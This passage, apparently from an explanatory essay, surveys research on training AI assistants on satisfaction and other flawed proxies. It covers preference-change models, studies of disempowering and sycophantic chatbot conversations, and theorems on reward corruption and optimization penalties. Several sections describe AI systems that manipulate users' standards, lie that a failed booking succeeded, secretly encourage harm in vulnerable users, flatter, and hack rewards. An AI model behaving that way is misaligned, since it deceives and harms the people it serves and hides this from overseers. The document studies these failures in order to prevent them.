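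An assistant that maximizes initial reward improves her care, earning 70, but it causes problems if she changes her mind for good reasons. Suppose she decides in week five that she would rather cook for herself, even if she does it badly, and no longer wants the hot dinners. The assistant keeps delivering them because they were good by her week-one standards. It might even try to stop her from changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player who initially wants only to deliver finished soups would come to enjoy handling onions if she tried it. A robot that maximizes the player's initial reward has a reason to block her way to the onions.

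Optimizing initial reward can also lead a system to change the person whose standards it is using. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he will hate being one. An assistant that follows his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he rates each period at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment in all. The next table applies them to the woman, on the assumption that she would keep her current standards if nobody tried to lower them.

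| Notion | How it judges each week | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the standards she holds that week | Persuades her |
| Final reward | By the standards she holds at the end | Persuades her |
| Initial reward | By the standards she held at the start | Improves her care |
| Natural shifts reward | By the standards she would have held that week without the assistant | Improves her care |
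| Constrained real-time reward | By the standards she holds that week, which the assistant may not alter | Improves her care |
| Myopic reward | By her current standards, one week at a time | Improves her care |
| Privileged reward | By standards that the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Requires a result at least as good as inaction by every set of standards she could come to hold | Nothing |

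The last result is odd because the woman loses her hot dinners over an objection she would have only if the assistant had manipulated her. ParetoUD is meant to allow only improvements that all of a person's possible selves would accept. By the lowered standards, ten weeks of better care are worth 80 and ten weeks of inaction are worth 90, so better care fails the test.

Six of the eight notions recommended at least one action that Carroll and colleagues judged undesirable across five examples of their own. The exceptions, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, were safe mostly because they recommended inaction, the first in all five examples and the second in four. Constrained real-time reward gives a good result for the woman only because better care was assumed not to change her standards. In practice, someone who gets hot dinners for a month will probably start to expect them, and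 the constraint would then rule out the dinners.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that the ratings must be wrong, and that the woman should rate that week much lower than 4 if she would truly hate to have her standards lowered. Her rating would have to be below −11 for better care to win over ten weeks, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 10. Once the assistant plans more than four weeks ahead, even a 1 isn't low enough to stop it from lowering her standards. Removing the limit on ratings doesn't help much. Carroll and colleagues point out that each self could then exaggerate to outvote the other, with no obvious place to stop. They also question whether the ratings of different selves can be added as if they were in the same units, which is the scale-use problem again.

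Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system knows every reward function and how it would change. Real systems would have to learn this from imperfect answers. But better knowledge of a person's ratings would not settle which changes are acceptable. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who objects at first but wants more of them once he believes them. In another, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise, which she resents while she is tired but welcomes once she has more energy. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, yet most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana.

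If the woman had a fall, a physiotherapist might help her accept that she will always need a walking frame, and she would stop rating every day against the years when she could run for a bus. The assistant might use the same kind of patient conversation to help her accept cold dinners. Both would lower her standards and raise her ratings by the same amount. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can evaluate the changes in themselves as well as the results. Before the assistant began any persuasion, somebody would then have to ask her which kinds she would welcome.

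## What has happened when AI systems and institutions were judged by satisfaction?

AI companies collect satisfaction ratings from users, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some train their systems on these ratings. Developers also ask people to compare answers and use the comparisons to train a preference model, a program that predicts which answer a person would prefer. They then adjust the assistant towards answers this model scores highly. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that these methods treat people's immediate preferences as a good guide to their longer-term interests.

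### Approval of conversations that could mislead

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where both lead authors worked. They called a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Unlike empowerment as channel capacity, this definition doesn't depend on how many options she has, so a deceived millionaire can be more disempowered than a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values.

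People can seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for each kind of potential, from none to severe. For beliefs, the potential was moderate if the assistant validated a questionable belief and severe if it confirmed a delusion. For actions, it was moderate if the user handed over a few significant decisions and severe if they handed over many across different parts of life.

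The researchers applied this method to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

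More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a program that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only on the severe cases. The severe rates are therefore rough, and Sharma and colleagues say that their method can't give precise estimates. But at their rate for severe distortion of beliefs, 0.076 per cent, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

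Users mostly asked for the kind of response they got. They asked whether they were in the wrong, or what to write to a former partner, and the assistant gave a verdict or wrote the message. When it distorted beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with users, and it rarely invented anything outright. Some users suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them. The assistant replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users then returned with a larger theory.

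To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8 per cent of them. The rate was higher for conversations that posed a moderate or severe risk, whether to beliefs, value judgements or actions. We would expect this if users reward agreement. However, the researchers couldn't observe how the same people would have rated a less obliging answer, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

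Timing could also explain part of the difference, because the researchers compared flagged conversations with the average for the whole period. The thumbs-up rate for all conversations rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later, and the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the same period. If every flagged conversation had come from June to October 2025, and users had liked them exactly as much as other conversations in those months, their thumbs-up rate would have been about 82.9 per cent, three points above the overall figure. A shift in subjects is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers found consistent patterns across subject areas.

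The higher ratings probably have more to do with moderate cases than with delusions. In the December sample, moderate cases outnumbered severe ones by about five to one for beliefs, ten to one for value judgements and fifty to one for actions.

The researchers looked for evidence that harm had actually occurred, such as a user who sent a message that Claude had drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". They found evidence of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent of the December conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, because many people who regret taking advice never go back to tell the assistant. Among the rated conversations, those with evidence of distorted actions or value judgements had thumbs-up rates below the baseline, partly because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify them. But users who had adopted false beliefs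 gave higher ratings than average. Most of them still held those beliefs, so they had no reason to rate the conversation badly.

The study doesn't measure welfare, and some of what it flags may do people good. In a further test, the researchers generated 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply. They sampled 32 replies to each and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose the best. Choosing from more replies, up to 32, hardly changed the share of chosen replies that were disempowering.

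One of the artificial users had work due at five, hadn't eaten by one o'clock and asked the assistant to "just decide for me". Two of the replies recommended eating first. The preference model scored the one that gave instructions at 0.838 and the one that ended by returning the decision to the user at −0.139. The study classed the first as disempowering, but it doesn't seem worse for a hungry person with a deadline. Favoring instructions would be more worrying if the user were asking whether to leave a marriage.

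### Training on approval from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on user ratings changes an assistant, which records of past conversations cannot show. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had trained it to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models, which gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

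They used four settings in which they expected approval to be misleading.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for what the user already wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
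| Advising on a risky choice | The user's good mood after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Discussing politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. In the booking case, the assistant can deceive anyone who can't see the error message, not just gullible users. If the elderly woman asks for a taxi and the firm's website is down, "your taxi is booked for ten" will get a better rating that evening than the truth, because she won't find out until the next morning.

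In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that these users would reward the assistant for encouraging something harmful. The assistant learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At first, gameable users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the assistant still told the groups apart when the researchers removed that clue.

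A simple example shows why training leads to this result. Suppose 2 per cent of users approve only of encouragement and 98 per cent approve only of sound advice. An assistant that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 per cent approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2 per cent. An assistant that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets 100 per cent. A manager who tracks average approval will see it rise by two percentage points, and nearly every conversation she reads will look fine.

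Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training, up to 75 per cent of the data, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. They also had another language model remove problematic conversations before the assistant could learn from them, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings. The assistant instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, which a reviewer would find harder to object to.

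Standard tests for sycophancy (unjustified agreement or flattery) and toxic language often showed no change after the training. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model's scores matched the original's. Adding the safety examples improved some scores while the assistant kept encouraging harmful behaviour. A company that relied on these tests could have believed it had solved the problem.

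The study shows what can happen, but its percentages do not apply to real users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice, and they call the setting with risky choices unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two turns long, because training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to increase the harm. However, the effect extended beyond one small model to several versions of Google's Gemma-2, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from human evaluators taught models to convince them that wrong answers were right. Such evaluators are harder to target individually than users, because the model usually has no information about them.

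### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because it had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users, even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had made several changes at once and thought they might have caused the problem in combination, so the episode doesn't show what user ratings would have done alone. It does show that an update with a rating-based reward could pass a large company's checks despite behaviour that the company soon regretted.

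OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because the flattery was obvious to many people. It would have taken much longer to notice a model that flattered only the most vulnerable 2 per cent of users. User complaints are also an uncertain safeguard because, as Anderson and colleagues note, users complain both when a model is too affirming and when it becomes cold.

### Advice that people liked

Experiments with human participants can separate the effects of flattery from the traits of people who seek it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) begins by comparing 11 leading models with people. The models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. If people endorsed 40 out of 100 actions, for example, the models would endorse about 60.

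They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. Even a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. For two experiments in an earlier version of the study, with 1,604 participants, Summarised Essays (2026), a website that condenses research papers, reports a 25 per cent rise in how right people thought they were and a 28 per cent fall in how likely they were to make amends.

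Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering model. According to the study's 2025 preprint, they trusted it more, rated its answers higher and more often said they would use it again. An exploratory analysis suggests that they were reluctant to make amends partly because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The woman's assistant, for example, might agree that her sister had been unreasonable about Christmas. She would then give it a 9 that evening, even though neither sister would call the other.

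This is stronger evidence of causation than Sharma and colleagues could get from transcripts, because the researchers controlled which kind of answer people received. But what people intend to do after one conversation may differ from what they do later. Making amends is also not always good for the person who does it, since some users were in the right. The loss may fall partly on the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't rate the answers.

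Advice can also please people without changing their welfare much in either direction. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. As *Tailored to you* (2026) recounts, participants talked to an AI system for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships, and about three quarters later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks later, these participants had gained no more well-being than people who had chatted with the system about their hobbies. Sharma and colleagues mention a randomised trial of sustained AI use by Kirk and colleagues that also found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being or psychosocial health.

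People following the advice is therefore little evidence that it helped them. A company that counted how many users took its assistant's suggestions would have reported a success in Luettgau's trial, but the well-being questions did not show one, although they were also self-reports. The trial did not find that the advice left people worse off, so it is much weaker evidence against judging assistants by short-term reactions than the experiments on flattery are.

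People do apply some judgement to the advice they receive. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. This judgement would offer less protection against an assistant whose training had rewarded convincing justifications, as in Wen's study.

### Patients and citizens

Hospitals had this problem before AI companies did. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Joshua Fenton and colleagues, 2012) studied about 52,000 American adults who had rated their health care between 2000 and 2007. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter spent about 9 per cent more on health care and were more likely to be admitted to hospital, but less likely to visit an emergency department. Their risk of death over the following years was 26 per cent higher, after the researchers adjusted for differences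 in health and other characteristics.

One explanation is that some doctors please patients by agreeing to drugs and tests they don't need. Another is that people who are sicker than their records show see their doctors more and come to value them more. The study adjusted for the illnesses and self-rated health in its data but could not rule this out. Matthew Manary and colleagues replied in 2013 that patients who report better care often have better outcomes, especially when surveys ask soon afterwards about particular things, such as how well a nurse explained a treatment. Patients are good judges of whether someone explained a treatment to them but not of whether they needed it.

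Fenton studied a period before October 2012, when Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, began tying part of hospitals' payments to patient surveys. If the association Fenton found is real, it would mean that satisfaction was already a poor proxy for survival before hospitals faced that financial pressure. The finding is sometimes cited as proof of what happens when hospitals chase satisfaction, but it cannot show how much worse the proxy became once money depended on it.

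Governments have less experience of this kind, and the case against making happiness a target is largely a prediction. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, who have done much to promote happiness research, argue that governments should not try to maximize a national happiness figure. They expect that once the figure mattered politically, a government would have an incentive to manipulate it, and citizens would have an incentive to misreport their happiness to influence policy. They would rather use happiness research to inform public debate and the design of institutions, and leave the decisions to democratic politics.

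A ministry could do some of what the woman's assistant can do, such as choosing a survey's wording and timing. It would have more trouble influencing each person just before they answered, and statisticians outside the government could run their own survey. Citizens also have little reason to lie in a sample of thousands, because one answer hardly moves the average. The woman is her assistant's only respondent, so she may have more reason to lie if a low number could bring her more visits or lose her an assistant she likes.

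### Well-being as a training target

Psychologists already have validated questionnaires for some of the delayed outcomes that Anderson and colleagues want companies to train on. Denton and colleagues also call for training that accounts for longer-term effects. They describe a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity at first, while the doctors' expertise gradually eroded, so a satisfaction survey in the first month would have recorded only the productivity gains.

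Companies have a practical reason to train on quick reactions instead. If the woman's assistant makes 3,000 remarks in a month and she then fills in one well-being questionnaire, the company has to work out which remarks affected her score. The score also depends on her hip, the weather and whether her sister came. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem, and Anderson and colleagues expect training to favour whatever signal is plentiful, which is usually approval of the latest answer.

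As a result, the evidence on the two kinds of welfare signal is very uneven. Short-term approval has failed under fairly modest pressure. In Williams's simulations, a few rounds of a simple training method made a small model lie about bookings, and OpenAI's problem arose after it added one reward to an existing mixture. The validated long-term measures have a better record, but they have mostly been used to measure outcomes in studies like Luettgau's, where nobody had trained the AI system to raise participants' well-being scores. A system trained on a monthly questionnaire would have a month between surveys to influence participants' answers.

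## What can be proved about the loss from optimizing a flawed measure?

Williams's simulations and OpenAI's withdrawn update show how far particular systems went wrong after particular amounts of training. A company about to deploy a stronger assistant needs a theorem to know the most that could go wrong. The main theorems are about scores and errors in general, so each can apply both to a count of the woman's activities and to her evening rating.

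### If any score could be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe an agent that moves between states of the world and collects a reward between 0 and 1 in each. The agent never sees this true reward. It sees

observed reward = C(s, true reward),

where s is the state and C is a corruption function, which can distort the reward differently in different states. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling a small lagoon to hit the same targets, and it lost every race with a high score. Nothing was broken in the boat race, where the designers had simply chosen a poor score. The model therefore covers conversion failures as well as measurement failures.

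A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for the world it is in, and its worst-case regret is its largest regret in any world that might be the real one. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

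The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose that over ten days the best policy in some world earns a total true reward of 9 and the worst earns 1. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 minus its original value, and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same scores and therefore behaves the same way. If it earns 6 in one world, it earns 4 in the other. The best policy earns 9 in either, so the agent's regrets are 3 and 5. Whatever it does, the two regrets add up to 8, so at least one of them is 4 or more, half the maximum possible regret.

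The mirror image for the woman's list of activities is a world in which each new option makes her life a little worse, and for her rating it is one in which she gives her highest numbers on her worst evenings. Both are absurd, but an assistant that has only the scores cannot rule them out. Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed and the true reward. The theorem is useful because it shows that any guarantee must assume something about the errors.

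They propose an assumption of limited corruption. Under it, the designers have ensured that some states are safe, meaning that the observed reward there is correct, and at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. Assuming instead that the observed reward is always close to the true one would fail in all their examples. The robot in the shower, for instance, observes the highest possible reward when the true one is very low.

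Limiting the number of corrupt states does not by itself protect an agent that searches for the best state. Even when at most two states are corrupt and most states are good, there are worlds in which an agent that maximizes observed reward has an average regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. When n is 100, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The woman's assistant could have 98 ways to improve her evening and two that only appear to, and use one of those two every night. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it cannot learn which states are corrupt and so settles on the one that looks best.

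### Judgements from outside the scored state

An agent usually learns what a state is worth only while it is in that state, so every reading about the shower comes from a sensor that the shower has broken. Everitt and colleagues show how much it helps to add what they call decoupled feedback, which lets the agent also learn about a state from elsewhere, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen what standing in the shower is worth.

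Suppose at most q of the places from which the agent can judge a state are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can judge each one either from a safe place or from more than 2q places. The proof uses a majority vote. If q is 2 and there are five places, at most two judgements are wrong, so the majority is correct. Once the agent knows the true rewards, it can optimize them however strongly, and its average regret falls towards zero.

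The guaranteed learning time is finite but can be very long. With 100 states, ten actions and an average of at most two steps between any two states, the bound in the proof is 80 billion steps. That figure assumes the agent explores at random, and one that explored more sensibly would presumably learn much faster.

Her daughter's house might be a safe place to get the woman's rating. On Sunday her daughter could ask how the evenings with the quiz programme compared with the evenings when her sister came. By then, the assistant's cheerful remark just before the usual question would have little effect. A visitor could check the list of activities by trying the stairlift. This would correct a false entry but would not show whether the woman has any use for the stairlift. To find a conversion failure, somebody has to ask her or watch what she does.

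A system that learns what a person wants by watching her actions can also go wrong. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which the system misreads her actions in one particular state. Because it has no other source of evidence about that state, it concludes that she likes it there and keeps her in it. They expect better results from systems that learn from careful human evaluations made in a safe setting, or from stories, which can be told almost anywhere about almost any situation. Combining several sources is probably safest.

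All this requires the corruption to affect the person's judgement only in some settings. Everitt and colleagues consider that realistic for faulty sensors, but less so for systematic mistakes in people's own judgement. If the assistant has spent a year teaching the woman to expect less, she will apply her lowered standards at her daughter's house, in the kitchen, at the clinic and on the telephone. Five judgements will then agree with each other and with the assistant's records. They will all be wrong by the standards she held a year ago, and a majority vote cannot detect an error they all share.

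### Choosing at random from good ordinary actions

If no reliable outside judgement is available, the company can limit how hard the assistant optimizes. One method is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It starts from a base policy, such as what an ordinary human carer would do. The assistant ranks the carer's possible actions by score, keeps the top fraction f, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the carer would take it.

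If the base policy's expected harm is H, the assistant's expected harm is at most

H / f.

Restricting the choice to a fraction f makes each remaining action at most 1/f times as likely as before, so it multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/f. With H = 0.001 and f = 0.05, the bound is 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02. Suppose one of the carer's 1,000 actions does one unit of harm and has the highest score. A maximizer would choose it every time, while the quantilizer chooses among the 50 highest-scoring actions and picks it one time in 50.

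The bound holds however misleading the score is, provided that harm is never negative, so that benefits elsewhere cannot offset it. But the bound weakens as the assistant becomes more selective. At f = 0.001 the bound in the example is 1, which is no better protection than the maximizer offers.

It also covers only a single choice. Over a year of evenings, the expected harm could reach 365 × 0.02 = 7.3 units, compared with 0.365 for the carer. Harm that takes several steps is a bigger problem. If three particular remarks on three evenings would turn the woman against her sister, the assistant could be 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 times as likely as the carer to make all three. The company could avoid this by quantilizing over plans for the whole year, but then it would need to know how often a carer's whole year does harm.

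Everitt and colleagues prove a related guarantee for an agent that can stay in any state it chooses. Their agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If a fraction c of the states is corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √c, and the average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √c)².

If ten of 10,000 states (0.1 per cent) are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.968. The theorem assumes that good states are plentiful, so at least 316 states score that high. At most ten of them are corrupt, so the agent picks a non-corrupt state at least about 97 per cent of the time, and its regret is at most about 0.06. The bound rises to 0.19 if 1 per cent of the states are corrupt, and to 0.53 if 10 per cent are.

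Randomness helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximizer prefers. It would achieve nothing if they were scattered at random. The method of randomizing also matters. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to an honest state and many others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. A soft-max policy, which usually favours higher-scoring actions but sometimes takes others, nearly always ends up in the corrupt state because so many actions lead there. A quantilizer that samples states would choose the honest one half the time. Similarly, if 900 of the assistant's best 1,000 plans are different wordings of one flattering question, choosing among the plans at random would help little. The soft maximization in Heitzig and Potham's system may have the same weakness.

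How well quantilization protects the woman depends on what carers normally do. Hardly any carer would sedate her to improve a rating or sell her house to buy options, so the bound protects her well against both. Mild flattery is more common. If 3 per cent of what a carer says is flattery, and flattery gets the best ratings, it could make up 60 per cent of what an assistant says when the assistant chooses from the top-rated 5 per cent. The same calculation applies if a carer spends 3 per cent of the shopping budget on things that nobody uses and those things add most to the count of options.

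### Staying close to behaviour that someone has checked

Quantilization ignores how good the proxy is. Laidlaw and colleagues use that information. They measure the proxy's quality by r, its correlation with the true reward under the base policy, and they penalize the trained system for spending its time differently from that policy. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence

χ² = average of (p_new / p_base − 1),

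where p_new and p_base are the shares of time that the trained system and the base policy spend in a given situation taking a given action, and the average is over what the trained system does. If the two behave identically, χ² is 0.

Let P be the gain in the proxy over the base policy, in standard deviations, and let G be the gain in the true reward, measured in the same way. Their theorem is

G ≥ (P − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r.

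One proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. The leftover has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By a standard inequality, a change in behaviour of size χ² can raise the leftover's average by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². If the proxy rises by more than that, the excess must come from the true reward.

Suppose ordinary care produces ten equally common kinds of evening, and the woman's ratings average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The assistant then picks one kind and arranges it every night, so χ² = 1/0.1 − 1 = 9 and √χ² = 3. If r = 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6, so the penalty is 1.8 standard deviations, or 2.7 points. Her average rating must exceed 8.7 for the theorem to guarantee that she is better off. If it reaches 9, the guaranteed gain in welfare is (2 − 1.8)/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations.

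If the assistant instead picks a kind of evening that used to happen once in 1,000, the penalty is about 19 standard deviations, or 28 points. No rating on a ten-point scale can rise that far, so the theorem could never guarantee that such a plan improves on the base policy. If the base policy never produced that kind of evening, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee. The assistant can always avoid doing worse than the base policy by copying it, but Laidlaw and colleagues do not promise that it will find an improvement.

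The penalty was tested in five simulations, including the traffic and tomato examples. The table gives the true reward (higher is better). The last two columns compare a penalty on the system's choice of action in each situation with the theorem's penalty on where the system spends its time.

| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on choice of action | Penalty on time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
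| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin for diabetes | −72,600 | −599,000 | −74,800 | −47,600 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same |

The insulin case shows why the two penalties differ. The proxy rewarded saving money on insulin, and a system that gave slightly less each time chose actions close to the base policy's. But the small differences added up until the patients' typical blood sugar was far outside the healthy range. An assistant that lowers the woman's expectations by one ordinary-sounding remark a day would also look normal on any given evening. The theorem's penalty would detect this only if the company's data recorded her expectations, because χ² compares only the situations that the model distinguishes.

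The table probably overstates how well the penalties work, since for each one the researchers report the strength that gave the highest true reward. A company that relies on a proxy because it can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same assumption further. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Their bound is

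G ≥ r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

For the evenings that raise the woman's average rating from 6 to 9, Liu's formula gives 0.26, compared with 0.25 from Laidlaw's. Both bounds become positive when P exceeds √(1 − r²) · √χ², so both guarantee improvement for the same plans. But Liu's formula gives the exact size of the worst case, which makes it a better target for training. Dividing it by r shows how strong the penalty should be relative to the proxy.

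| Correlation r | Laidlaw's strength, √(1 − r²) | Liu's strength, √(1 − r²)/r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, their method achieved better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's, and its true rewards were about as good. They also found that Laidlaw's trained systems sometimes entered situations that the base policy never reached, which the penalty should have prevented. This happened because the neural network that estimates p_new / p_base had received too little training. More training helped, but the part of the error that comes from limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data.

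Liu's worst-case figures leave out the runs that entered such unfamiliar situations, because no bound applies there. The paper reports separately how often this happened. There is also no principled way yet to choose r, so the researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin.

In a variant of the method, the designers list the features that the true reward might depend on, which rules out many implausible worst cases. This variant did well when the list was complete and less well when the true reward depended on a missing feature. A company could list features such as sleep, pain and companionship for the woman, but the method would protect her less well if the list left out her sister.

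These theorems require the company to know how well its proxy tracked welfare before anyone optimized the proxy. The company can't estimate r from either kind of proxy alone. It would need some measure of welfare to compare with a count of activities, and a better measure of welfare than her rating to compare with the rating.

### How large the errors can get

Another group of theorems leaves out the base policy and asks what happens when someone selects the highest-scoring plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the score as

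M = G + ξ,

where G is now the goal itself and ξ (xi) is the error. In most of their theorems the error is independent of the goal, so knowing how good a plan is gives no information about its error. The outcome then depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Normal distributions have light tails. Power laws, which often describe the sizes of cities or fortunes, have heavy ones.

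An example shows why the tails matter. Suppose the true values of the assistant's plans are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The score is correct except for one plan in 1,000, chosen at random, where a glitch adds between 100 and 1,000 points. If the assistant picks the highest-scoring of ten plans, it will rarely encounter a glitch, and the chosen plan is worth about 9 on average. With 1,000 plans, the average falls to 6.8. With 10,000, the chosen plan almost certainly has a glitch and is worth about 5 on average, the same as a plan picked at random.

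El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove smoother versions of this for several pairs of distributions.

| Goal | Error | As selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Exponential (light tail) | The goal rises and then levels off |
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The score becomes an even better guide |
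| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | The score and the goal become negatively correlated among top plans |

In the first row, if the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the average error is 0.1, the goal levels off at about 0.9. In the second row, a fraction r² of each extra point of score reflects the goal, where r is the correlation between the score and the goal. If r is 0.8, that fraction is 64 per cent, however strict the selection.

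In the third row, harder optimization loses the gains that moderate optimization would have brought, but it does not leave the person worse off than an average plan would. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with a power-law error, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of plans than √(1 − r²)/r, the same expression as Liu's penalty. This threshold is nearly half of all plans at r = 0.9 and 14 per cent at r = 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The threshold can be too strict if the goal also has a fairly heavy tail. In one such example, with a nearly perfect correlation, the harm appeared only when the selection was as strict as one plan in four million, although the formula puts the limit at one in 256.

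The error's tail also affects how well the penalties that developers use in practice work. Training on human feedback usually includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the logarithm of p_new / p_base and so grows much more slowly than χ². *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty is enough if the error has a light tail, because relaxing it then lets the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true value. If the error has a heavy tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model.

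For example, suppose the original model gives a certain strange answer once in a trillion conversations, and the score has a flaw that gives that answer a million points. Training raises the rate to one in 1,000 conversations. The average score rises by 1,000 points, although the other 999 in every 1,000 conversations are unchanged. The KL divergence is only about 0.02, but χ² is about a million.

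Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error, because heavy tails are common in many real applications.

### When the assistant chooses the errors

Manipulation, unlike a random glitch, produces errors that are not independent of how good a plan is. An assistant that spends the evening steering the woman's answer has less time to cook or arrange a visit, so the plans with the largest errors tend to do the least for her. Sedation is the extreme case, because it leaves her with very little of a life and makes it easy to get her to answer "ten".

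Independence can fail for means-based proxies even without manipulation. When the assistant trades the taxis to her sister's house for the 64-colour lamp, the same decision raises the count and lowers her welfare.

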